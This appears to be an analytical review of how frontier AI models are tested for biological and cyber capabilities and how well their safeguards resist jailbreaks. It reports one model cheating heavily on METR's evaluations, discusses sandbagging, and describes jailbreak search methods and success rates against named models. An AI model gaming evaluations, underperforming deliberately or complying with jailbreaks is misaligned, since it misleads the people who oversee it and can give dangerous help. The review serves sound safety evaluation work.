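A model can outscore virologists on a test and still leave novices no more likely to finish the work. The test measures the model's answers, while the students in the trial had to know what to ask, judge the reply and then do the lab work themselves. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, even though an expert would often want to see a photograph of the cells. They had particular trouble with the DNA task because the models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

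Because a novice must complete every task to succeed, a model can also be a real help with one task and make almost no visible difference to the final outcome. Suppose an unaided novice has a 60% chance of growing the cells, a 30% chance of assembling the DNA and a 35% chance of producing the virus. The chance of doing all three is 6.3%. If a model raises the chance of growing the cells to 75% and doesn't help with the other tasks, the chance of doing all three rises to only 7.9%, or about one more successful person in a group of 76.

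The models may also have raised the completion rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit.

The laboratory trial is better evidence against a large effect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) had proposed a threshold that a trial could test. An AI system would cross it if a randomised trial found that the system raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and if experts also judged that it helped to produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti, who later became a senior author on the laboratory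 trial, estimated that such a system would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody added safeguards. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. He gave very wide ranges around these figures.

A standard calculation from the trial's completion counts gives a range for the effect of AI access, from roughly 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. A doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, falls within that range, but a rise of 10 points does not. On the trial's tasks, the models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the kind of effect Righetti had in mind. But those tasks were simpler than making influenza, and nobody knows how the effect would change on harder ones.

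The trial's results modestly support OpenAI's April determination. They are more direct evidence than any test score because the trial measured something close to what the threshold describes. OpenAI couldn't have relied on them, since they came ten months later.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. An attacker might have more training than these students, more than eight weeks, better software built around the models and much stronger motivation, and newer models may help more. The trial also left out steps that could make an attack harder, such as setting up a laboratory and getting materials without attracting attention. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board and gave input on parts of the design, but had no authority over the design.

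### After developers stopped ruling the capability out

Once the leading developers began treating their flagship models as above the threshold, a high score on a biology test no longer counted against a developer's conclusion, as with ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller, cheaper models, Terra and Luna. By July 2026 OpenAI was treating all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and it did the same for the updated versions of Sol and Luna that it released in August.

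SecureBio found that Sol beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests and set a record among models on three. Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test even without OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 43.8% for o3. On a test of facts that only a handful of specialists know, it scored 68%, about nine points above its predecessor, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had already exceeded all of SecureBio's expert scores that April.

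SecureBio's staff also judged that a version of Sol without safeguards gave "meaningful expert uplift" on work that could be used for good or harm, though a person still had to make up for the model's poor judgement. They based this on specialists' questioning of the model rather than on a trial, and OpenAI's High threshold is about help to novices, not experts.

After the limited release, SecureBio also tested Sol's safeguards with a mixture of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts. Sol answered 99% of the safe ones correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems on this test refused more than 90%. OpenAI had described the safeguards for this launch as its most robust yet. That may still be true, since its best safeguards so far may be weaker than a competitor's. OpenAI also relies on measures that a set of single prompts doesn't test, such as bans.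 Still, a model that outscores every expert and answers a third of high-risk prompts is more concerning than a weak model with the same refusal rate.

Michael Richter of Binghamton University also criticized how models handle risky questions, but presented part of the evidence as a measure of capability. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Richter asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 73 harmless science questions in everyday language, and asked Meta's Muse Spark 21 of them. Richter measured the practical detail in each answer by counting its numbers, such as times, temperatures and volumes. Of the three models that answered all the questions, Gemini scored highest on 78% of them.

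Counting the numbers in an answer is a poor measure of capability. It gives a wrong number the same credit as a right one, counts repeated values more than once and favours long answers. Gemini's answers averaged about 3,400 characters, compared with 2,000 for ChatGPT and 1,700 for Claude. Richter treats an answer without numbers as a sign of excessive caution, but a model could explain well why steel is strong without giving any.

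Richter then held four longer conversations with Gemini about dangerous substances, of 8 to 19 prompts each. Gemini gave practical details in all four, one of which Richter held through Google's search page without logging in. In another, Gemini answered questions about spreading a harmful substance and then helped find a crowded place, apparently without connecting the two requests. To confirm these accounts without publishing the details, Richter had a Gemini browser agent read the conversations and mark statements about them as true or false. This supports the claim that the text exists, but not that the text is accurate or would help anyone.

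Richter argues that Gemini gives uplift by assembling and troubleshooting information, while accepting that some of it is easy to find elsewhere. But no novices used the answers, and nobody compared them with search engine results. The conversations are therefore better evidence that Gemini's safeguards missed some worrying requests than that the model had crossed a capability threshold.

### Where developers still say "below"

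In April 2025, OpenAI also placed o3 and o4-mini below High in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The outside testers it invited broadly agreed. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges and 7 of 13 medium ones, but none of the four hard ones. It concluded that o3 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. METR found that o3 could complete longer tasks than METR had projected from earlier trends, but did not think the results showed a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI summarised both sets of findings in its system card.

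OpenAI still claimed that GPT-5.6 was below the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in AI self-improvement. It based the cybersecurity conclusion on tests in which Sol and Terra found software flaws and wrote parts of attacks, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. An outsider could challenge this conclusion by getting either model to complete such an attack with a better scaffold. That July, an OpenAI model broke into a real website during a test by Irregular, but this would count strongly against the conclusion only if the model was Sol or Terra, the site was well defended and the model completed the whole attack without help.

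METR's tests of Sol might have helped check the self-improvement claim, since an AI system that can do research by itself needs to complete long tasks. But R&D World reported that the model cheated so much during the tests that METR could not produce a figure. METR therefore neither confirmed nor contradicted OpenAI's conclusion. Cheating can raise a model's score without showing that it can do the work, but testers who count every attempt that involved cheating as a failure may miss tasks the model could have completed honestly.

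## How much of the disagreement comes from testing effort?

An outside team might get further with GPT-5.6 Sol than OpenAI did in its hacking tests just by giving the model better tools or more attempts, without either side having made a mistake. In the best-documented cases, testers who tried harder raised an unchanged model's score by more than 50 percentage points. An apparent contradiction between a developer and an outside tester may therefore come mostly from a difference in effort.

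### What testers can vary

Elicitation has several parts. Some cost almost nothing, such as rewording a prompt, while others need access that only the developer can give.

| Part of elicitation | Outsider with an ordinary account | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: instructions and worked examples | Yes | Yes |
| Tools, such as web search or a debugger | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold | Yes, with enough time and skill | Yes |
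| Reasoning budget: how much the model can work through before it answers | Within the settings on offer | Any amount |
| Number of attempts | Until money or usage limits run out | Until time or computing power runs out |
| Further training | Only if the developer sells it | Yes |
| Removal of refusals | Only through a jailbreak | Yes, with a separate version of the model |

Invited testers fall somewhere in between, depending on what the developer gives them. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can do everything in the table, including training it further.

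Outside testers have more time than the developer's own testers because they can keep trying new scaffolds after a release. Some may also know more about hacking or virology.

### How repeated attempts change the result

If a model solves a hacking task in 2% of attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*k*, or about 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. An honest tester who tries once will almost certainly report that the model can't do the task, while an equally honest tester who tries a hundred times will probably report that it can.

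The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. When the 2% is an average over many tasks, repeated attempts usually help less. If the model solves half the tasks in 4% of attempts and can never solve the other half, a hundred attempts at each task will solve about 49% of all the tasks, rather than the calculated 87%.

A short run of failures rules out very little. A model that fails eight times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred failures in a row, the upper limit is about 3%.

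The hundred-attempt figure is more worrying if an attacker can recognise the attempt that worked. In hacking this is often easy, because the attacker can see whether the program crashes. A novice with a hundred suggested fixes for a failed cell culture, only two of them right, would have to try them one by one in the laboratory. Repeated attempts therefore probably add more to the danger in cybersecurity than in biology.

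### Two reruns from 2024

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in short computer programs. No model did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the tests were unrealistically hard. They worked at Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown software flaws. Meta had given each model a whole program and asked for a single answer in a fixed format. The model couldn't write out any reasoning or check whether its answer worked.

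Glazunov and Brand reran two of the tests with a scaffold called Naptime. It let the model browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger for up to 16 steps, and it checked each answer automatically. They allowed up to 20 separate attempts per task. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on more advanced memory errors.

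They then noticed that some of the advanced problems had an easy solution the designers hadn't intended. Without that shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Its average scores, with the shortcut removed and an error detector added to the advanced test, were:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
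| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory errors | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, the scaffold produced most of the improvement even with one attempt. On the advanced errors, the scaffold and the extra attempts each added 0.06 alone, but together they added 0.29. A tester who tried them separately could have concluded that neither helped much.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, also raised its 20-attempt score on buffer overflows from 0.26 to 0.72. But the Naptime scaffold hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model tested without that sentence. Its 20-attempt score was 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complicated set of tools.

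They also thought that models had to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to security researchers. Every test program contained a flaw, but much of the real work is deciding where to look. Meta's scores greatly understated what the models could do on these tests, but Meta may still have been right that the models weren't yet disruptive.

Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reran InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles, for the research group Palisade Research (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024). Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 puzzles it attempted, or 29%. The Palisade team's system solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

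Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Palisade team used a different model, GPT-4o, with planning help from OpenAI's o1-preview, and a slightly different selection of puzzles. The team's tests of GPT-4o on the same 85 puzzles are more informative. In a basic setup, GPT-4o solved 26 puzzles with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. In the improved setup, it solved 79 with at most five attempts at each and no help from o1-preview.

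The improved setup was fairly ordinary. The team installed standard hacking tools, allowed the model 30 steps instead of 10, and used ReAct, a well-known prompting method in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action.

GPT-4o may have seen some of the answers in training. When the researchers told the system to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven may have been easy. It also sometimes submitted the answer to a different puzzle. Even if all nine were memorised, the system would still have solved 72 others. Memorised answers would also have helped GPT-4o in the basic setup, so they probably explain little of the rise from 26 to 79.

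Turtayev and colleagues say their result contradicts earlier work suggesting that leading models can't do cybersecurity, including OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. The result does make low scores on high-school cybersecurity puzzles less reassuring. But solving those puzzles falls far short of OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, which a model can reach by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The result therefore doesn't show that any determination was wrong.

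### A controlled comparison of scaffolds in 2026

Models have improved greatly since 2024, so they might now need less help from scaffolds, the software around them. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general tasks such as researching something online or reading a file. Each model had three attempts at each question. The scaffolds were a standard ReAct loop, one that made the model write a full plan before starting, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

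On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer, a gap of 28 percentage points. These scores exclude attempts affected by a software error involving Anthropic's API. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 6 points.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty attempts left out, this was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. It was not true on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Dangerous tasks are usually hard, so developers can't assume that a better model will show its full ability in a simple test.

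The ReAct scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the others, so its structure may not account for the whole gap. That matters little here, since tools are part of elicitation too. A more serious limitation is that Starace turned off the models' reasoning to save money, because models that can reason at length before answering might make up for a poor scaffold.

Making more tool calls didn't reliably produce better answers. On the harder questions, the models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, about 9 with the planner, actor and reviewer scaffold, and 6 with the plan-first scaffold. No scaffold was best for every model. The plan-first scaffold gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its best result on the harder questions, but Haiku scored only 22.6% with it on the easier ones. A tester who spends months perfecting one scaffold may therefore still miss a large part of what a model can do.

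### Can small models match Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. It reported that the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Critics soon argued that much smaller models could do similar work with enough scaffolding. If so, people had underestimated models that were already public.

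The main evidence came from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells AI-based vulnerability detection. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, along with some context, and all eight found the flaw. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only GPT-OSS-120b gave the full explanation, and another model classified the code as secure.

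A reader then tried the corrected FreeBSD code on one of the models, which still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check on more models, with three runs each. Three models that had found the real flaw in every run also reported a flaw in the corrected code in every run. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run on both versions. A model's report of a flaw is uninformative if the model also reports one in the corrected code, so the eight-out-of-eight result is much weaker evidence than it looks.

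Semgrep, another security company, objected that finding a flaw is far harder than recognising one that someone else has already located. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, searched the whole file containing each flaw, with eight runs per model. No model gave a complete and correct account of either flaw as its main finding in any run. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD flaw, giving a partly correct account in two of its eight runs. When the models saw only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave a partly correct account every time.

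Fort also built a scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that didn't need anyone to point out the right function. A cheap model first writes notes on a file, then searches it for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. With this scanner, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs on the whole file, compared with two partial successes in Semgrep's eight runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the two companies graded the answers differently, but the results suggest that Semgrep's simple prompt missed some of what GPT-5.4 could do.

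Fort built the scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw, so he knew what kind of mistake it needed to find. A better test was his scan of about 35,000 files in the kernel, the core of the FreeBSD operating system. He used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with coding assistants and reported several bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them and were still investigating a memory error that appeared to be 26 years old.

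This is good evidence that a small model can help find real, previously unknown bugs. But much of the system's ability may have come from Fort and the coding assistants picking out the real bugs. The fees for all this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, came to less than $100, not counting anyone's time. Fort acknowledged that the scanner would probably miss more complicated flaws.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside rerun of the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run changed that impression.

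Anthropic also needed many attempts to find the OpenBSD flaw. A comment in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion started by dominicq, quotes the company's explanation that this took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If only one run in a thousand finds a flaw, eight runs have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Semgrep's models had an easier task because they already had the right file, but eight failed runs would still be weak evidence of what a thousand might find.

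The replications also cover only part of what Anthropic reported. Mythos found flaws and also wrote working attacks. Fort asked small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible ideas, but he didn't give them tools or test whether the ideas worked. He argued only that Mythos's abilities were less exclusive than Anthropic's announcement implied, and he didn't deny that it was highly capable.

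Other writers went further. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says sceptics widely cited Fort's first post as proof that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated the model's abilities. The Decoder expressed that view in its headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) said a smaller, cheaper model needed more scaffolding but was "just as good". Fort's experiments don't support that claim. Schneier's main example, GPT-5.5, is stronger because UK AISI had found it comparable to Mythos, but it was a leading model, not a small one.

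### What developers promise about effort

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything that the attacker it has in mind could get out of the model. The testing effort should also match the access OpenAI plans to give. For example, if it plans to release a model's parameters, its testers should try training the model further, since attackers could do the same.

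OpenAI describes the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch objects that the point of testing for danger is to find an upper bound. A developer needs to know the most a model could do before deciding that it is safe to release without stronger safeguards, and a test score gives only a minimum.

A developer can deal with this by adding a margin to its scores for what others might achieve later. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are. A 10-point margin would have been too small for Opus 4.7 on GAIA, where the choice of scaffold changed the score by 14 or 28 points, and far too small for GPT-4o on the hacking puzzles.

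Extra testing effort may not help if a model deliberately does badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If this happens, OpenAI plans to find a way to overcome the behaviour or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored.

Other companies' promises may be no more precise. One *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which METR hosts on its website, requires "state-of-the-art elicitation" and sets points during development and deployment that trigger lighter or fuller tests. OpenAI promises the "best presently-available scaffolds". Both phrases cover only methods that exist at the time, so neither company promises to anticipate future ones. An outsider also can't tell from either phrase whether ten attempts per task are enough, or how many weeks staff should spend on a scaffold.

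OpenAI commits to watching for new elicitation techniques after release and reassessing its tests "as needed". Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against a risk-management standard under which a company should update its protections when scaffolds improve, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Too little effort, or progress since release?

Suppose a developer reports in March that a model scores 30% on a hacking test, and in November an outsider gets 80% from the same snapshot. The gap counts against the developer's testing only if the developer could have got a similar score in March. If the outsider used a published scaffold from the previous year and spent a few hundred dollars, the developer probably didn't try hard enough. But if the outsider relied on a technique invented in October, the March test may have been good.

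The best way to tell is to rerun the outsider's method without anything invented since March. The Palisade team did something close to this with its hacking puzzles. Its best setup, which used o1-preview to plan the work, solved 81 puzzles. When the team used a version of GPT-4o released about a month earlier for the planning instead, the setup solved 79. Almost all the improvement over the basic setup was therefore possible without the newer model.

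Better models alone made much less difference. With one attempt per puzzle in the basic setup, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 solved 40 puzzles and o1-preview, released 15 months later, solved 49. GPT-4o solved 53 more with the better setup and extra attempts. Low scores in the basic setup had more to do with weak testing than with the models' limits.

Project Naptime also suggests that testing effort explains some of the disagreement. Debuggers, scripts and repeated attempts were not new in 2024, and Glazunov and Brand used some of the same models as Meta. But Meta's researchers were comparing many companies' models on a standard test, so they had less reason to seek each model's best performance than a developer deciding whether to release its own.

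How much testing effort can reasonably be expected of a developer also depends on the attacker in question. A novice is unlikely to build a tool like Naptime, so a framework that concerns only novices might reasonably leave it out. But once somebody publishes such a tool, a novice can download it. Fort released his scanner publicly, for example, so a developer testing a small model's hacking ability now has little excuse for using only a bare prompt.

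Outsiders often can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from testing effort, because they may not know which scaffold the developer used or how many attempts it made, and the original model snapshot may no longer be available. In such cases, a large improvement from an old, low-effort method is the best public evidence of weak testing.

### When outsiders find nothing

Developers can sometimes elicit much more capability from a model than outsiders can, especially when safeguards block dangerous answers, as they did in one of SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider who reports that a released model failed to help may have measured only its refusals.

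Running out of money and technical problems can also hide a model's abilities. Starace ran out of Anthropic credit during the GAIA study. The software error affected so many of Opus 4.7's attempts that counting them as wrong halved the apparent benefit of a better scaffold. Some of Semgrep's runs, including three of DeepSeek R1's eight on the FreeBSD function, produced an empty or refused response. Semgrep recorded these separately, but a tester who counted only correct answers would have mistaken them for a lack of ability.

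Results can mislead even when one tester runs all the tests, if some models get more effort than others. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI agents can complete, and did less for the others. A low score after light elicitation may reflect either a weaker model or the lack of effort.

A disappointing result may also reflect the software being tested. A commenter on Schneier's post cited an account by Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used program curl, of a Mythos analysis of its code. The analysis found only one new vulnerability and an ordinary bug, and raised three false alarms. The commenter saw this as a minor advance over earlier models. But developers had already used AI tools on curl for months, so Mythos may have had few flaws left to find.

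## How well do safeguards on hosted models hold up?

In 2026, outside testers found that the safeguards on some leading hosted models resisted every common jailbreak they tried, while those on others failed against hundreds. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had the best results, which broadly support what those companies say about their safeguards. But experts at UK AISI have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, and even the best-defended models answer a few dangerous questions without a jailbreak.

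### How researchers measure safeguards

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak gets a response graded as compliant. A jailbreak that works on 54 of 72 requests has a rate of 75%. Some researchers instead report an average over many attacks, which can be low even when a few of the attacks always work. If 20 attacks out of 1,000 work on every request and the other 980 never work, the average is only 2%, but an attacker who finds one of the 20 can get a compliant response to every request.

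UK AISI records how many hours its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. This measure accounts for attackers learning from their failures, as real ones do, but the result depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Davies, who works on these tests, calls it a "pretty rough metric".

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimates how much an attacker would have to pay in model fees to find a universal jailbreak. These estimates make models easy to compare, but they apply only to FAR.AI's search method.

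### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half are technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

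The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72. The team called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

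| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, and nearly half were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against the other two models. The team also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI.

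Grok and Gemini did poorly except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert had found ten such jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5.

The team also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak, to see what the companies' filters blocked before the model wrote anything. Anthropic's filters blocked every request to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's filters blocked at least 80% of the biology and cyber requests but less than 20% in the other domains, including chemistry, which OpenAI's High classification covers together with biology. The attacks failed in those domains too, so the model's trained refusals probably stopped many of them. Google's filters blocked at least 97% of the biology requests and almost nothing else, which fits the pattern of Gemini's failures under random search.

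Without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 for none.

### How reliable was the grading?

FAR.AI used another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade the responses. A response counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. To check the grader, FAR.AI's staff read 600 responses. The grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

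These error rates are probably a little too low. The staff rechecked only the responses where they had disagreed with the grader, so they could not find cases where both had made the same mistake. Before this recheck, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

The grader missed a third of the successes in biology, which makes models look safer than they are. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67%, and FAR.AI would not count it as universal. The errors can't be spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed the cut-off. But the missed successes still make the lack of universal biology jailbreaks weaker evidence of good safeguards.

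The grader's miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown. The staff read 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after the second look, judged that none was a real success, so the sample could not show how often the grader misses one. That is reassuring about those two models, but the staff did not do the same check on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the dollar figures mean

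FAR.AI's cost estimate assumes that an attacker has its toolkit and tries the attacks in random order. The attacker tests each attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on about 95 more to check that it is reliable. The cost depends on the price of a query and on how many attacks the attacker must try before one works.

Suppose a query costs 5 cents and one attack in 50 is universal. Testing 50 attacks on eight requests each costs $20. If five pass and the attacker tests each on 95 more requests, that adds about $24, for a total of $44. FAR.AI also raises the cost estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies, since an attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

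When no attack works, this method can give only a minimum cost, not an estimate. After 1,000 failures, the true share of universal jailbreaks among such attacks could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, FAR.AI estimates that searching until one turned up would cost about $14,200. The true share could be much lower, which would raise the cost, or zero, in which case no amount of spending would find one.

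The minimum depends more on the size of the test than on the model. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, so the figure can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is better defended than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the assumptions FAR.AI tried, but the size of the gap changed. If the attacker skips the first quick test, the cost for Grok 4.5 rises from $102–$206, depending on the domain, to $719–$954, while the minimum for the two strongest models stays at $14,200.

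FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It claims $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and random search found no jailbreak in biology. The announcement also lists a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, while the technical report estimates $206. The report describes more than one way to calculate costs, which may explain the difference.

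None of these figures includes the attacker's time or the risk of a ban. Someone who sends thousands of requests about weapons from one account is easy to notice. The estimate also leaves out attackers whose attacks work better than random ones. The expert's attacks on Gemini were about 26 times as likely to be universal as the random ones.

### The Minimal Standard and the companies' replies

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails if known or easily discovered jailbreaks of the kinds FAR.AI collected reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Timm and colleagues say that failing means a model lacks defences other companies already use, but that passing doesn't make it secure.

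This is a fair way to use the results, because the test left out much of what a skilled attacker could do. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can work better against strong defences but take more resources. It also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Earlier research found that some jailbreaks make a model less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work showing that this effect disappears as models improve.

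Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security" because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection has merit because FAR.AI's count gives a jailbreak that produces common knowledge about explosives the same weight as one that produces expert help with a nerve agent. In November the Frontier Model Forum, to which Google belongs, proposed grading severity by how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). But an attack has to work on three-quarters of a domain's requests to count as universal, so differences in severity aren't enough to dismiss 249 universal jailbreaks.

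The results don't contradict Google DeepMind's determination that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That determination was about what the model could do, while FAR.AI tested whether it would refuse. Google DeepMind had also added some protections as a precaution. If the determination was correct, the jailbreaks are less dangerous than their number suggests, but if it was wrong, there was little to stop people from using the model's dangerous capabilities outside biology.

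Anthropic said the findings "reflect the sustained investment we've made in our safeguards". OpenAI and Grok's developer did not respond to a request for comment. Timm and colleagues also credit investment, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had been improving layered safeguards for a year or more.

All four companies have since had time to release new models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which the tracker added in November, that chance was 6.2% for biological weapons and 5.7% for chemical weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 chemical weapons attempts would have a 69% chance of at least one success with Gemini and a 25% chance with GPT. These figures are not comparable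 with FAR.AI's, because one success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. The jailbreaks had success rates of 98% and 89%, respectively.

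Some of that difference arises because the expert broke the first model with a published attack, and the 10 minutes don't include the time spent developing it. The second model required a new and more complicated attack. If someone published that attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next person might also need only a few minutes. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack alone.

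Protection also varies by type of harm within a single model. In one model, experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes to find one for other kinds of harm. The institute attributes this partly to safeguards that cover only one subject, such as a filter for biology. Harmful requests with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

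Models from different companies varied almost as much. One recent model took about 30 minutes to break for biological misuse, while another took around five hours, according to Davies. More capable models were hardly any better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort the company puts into them, which fits FAR.AI's results.

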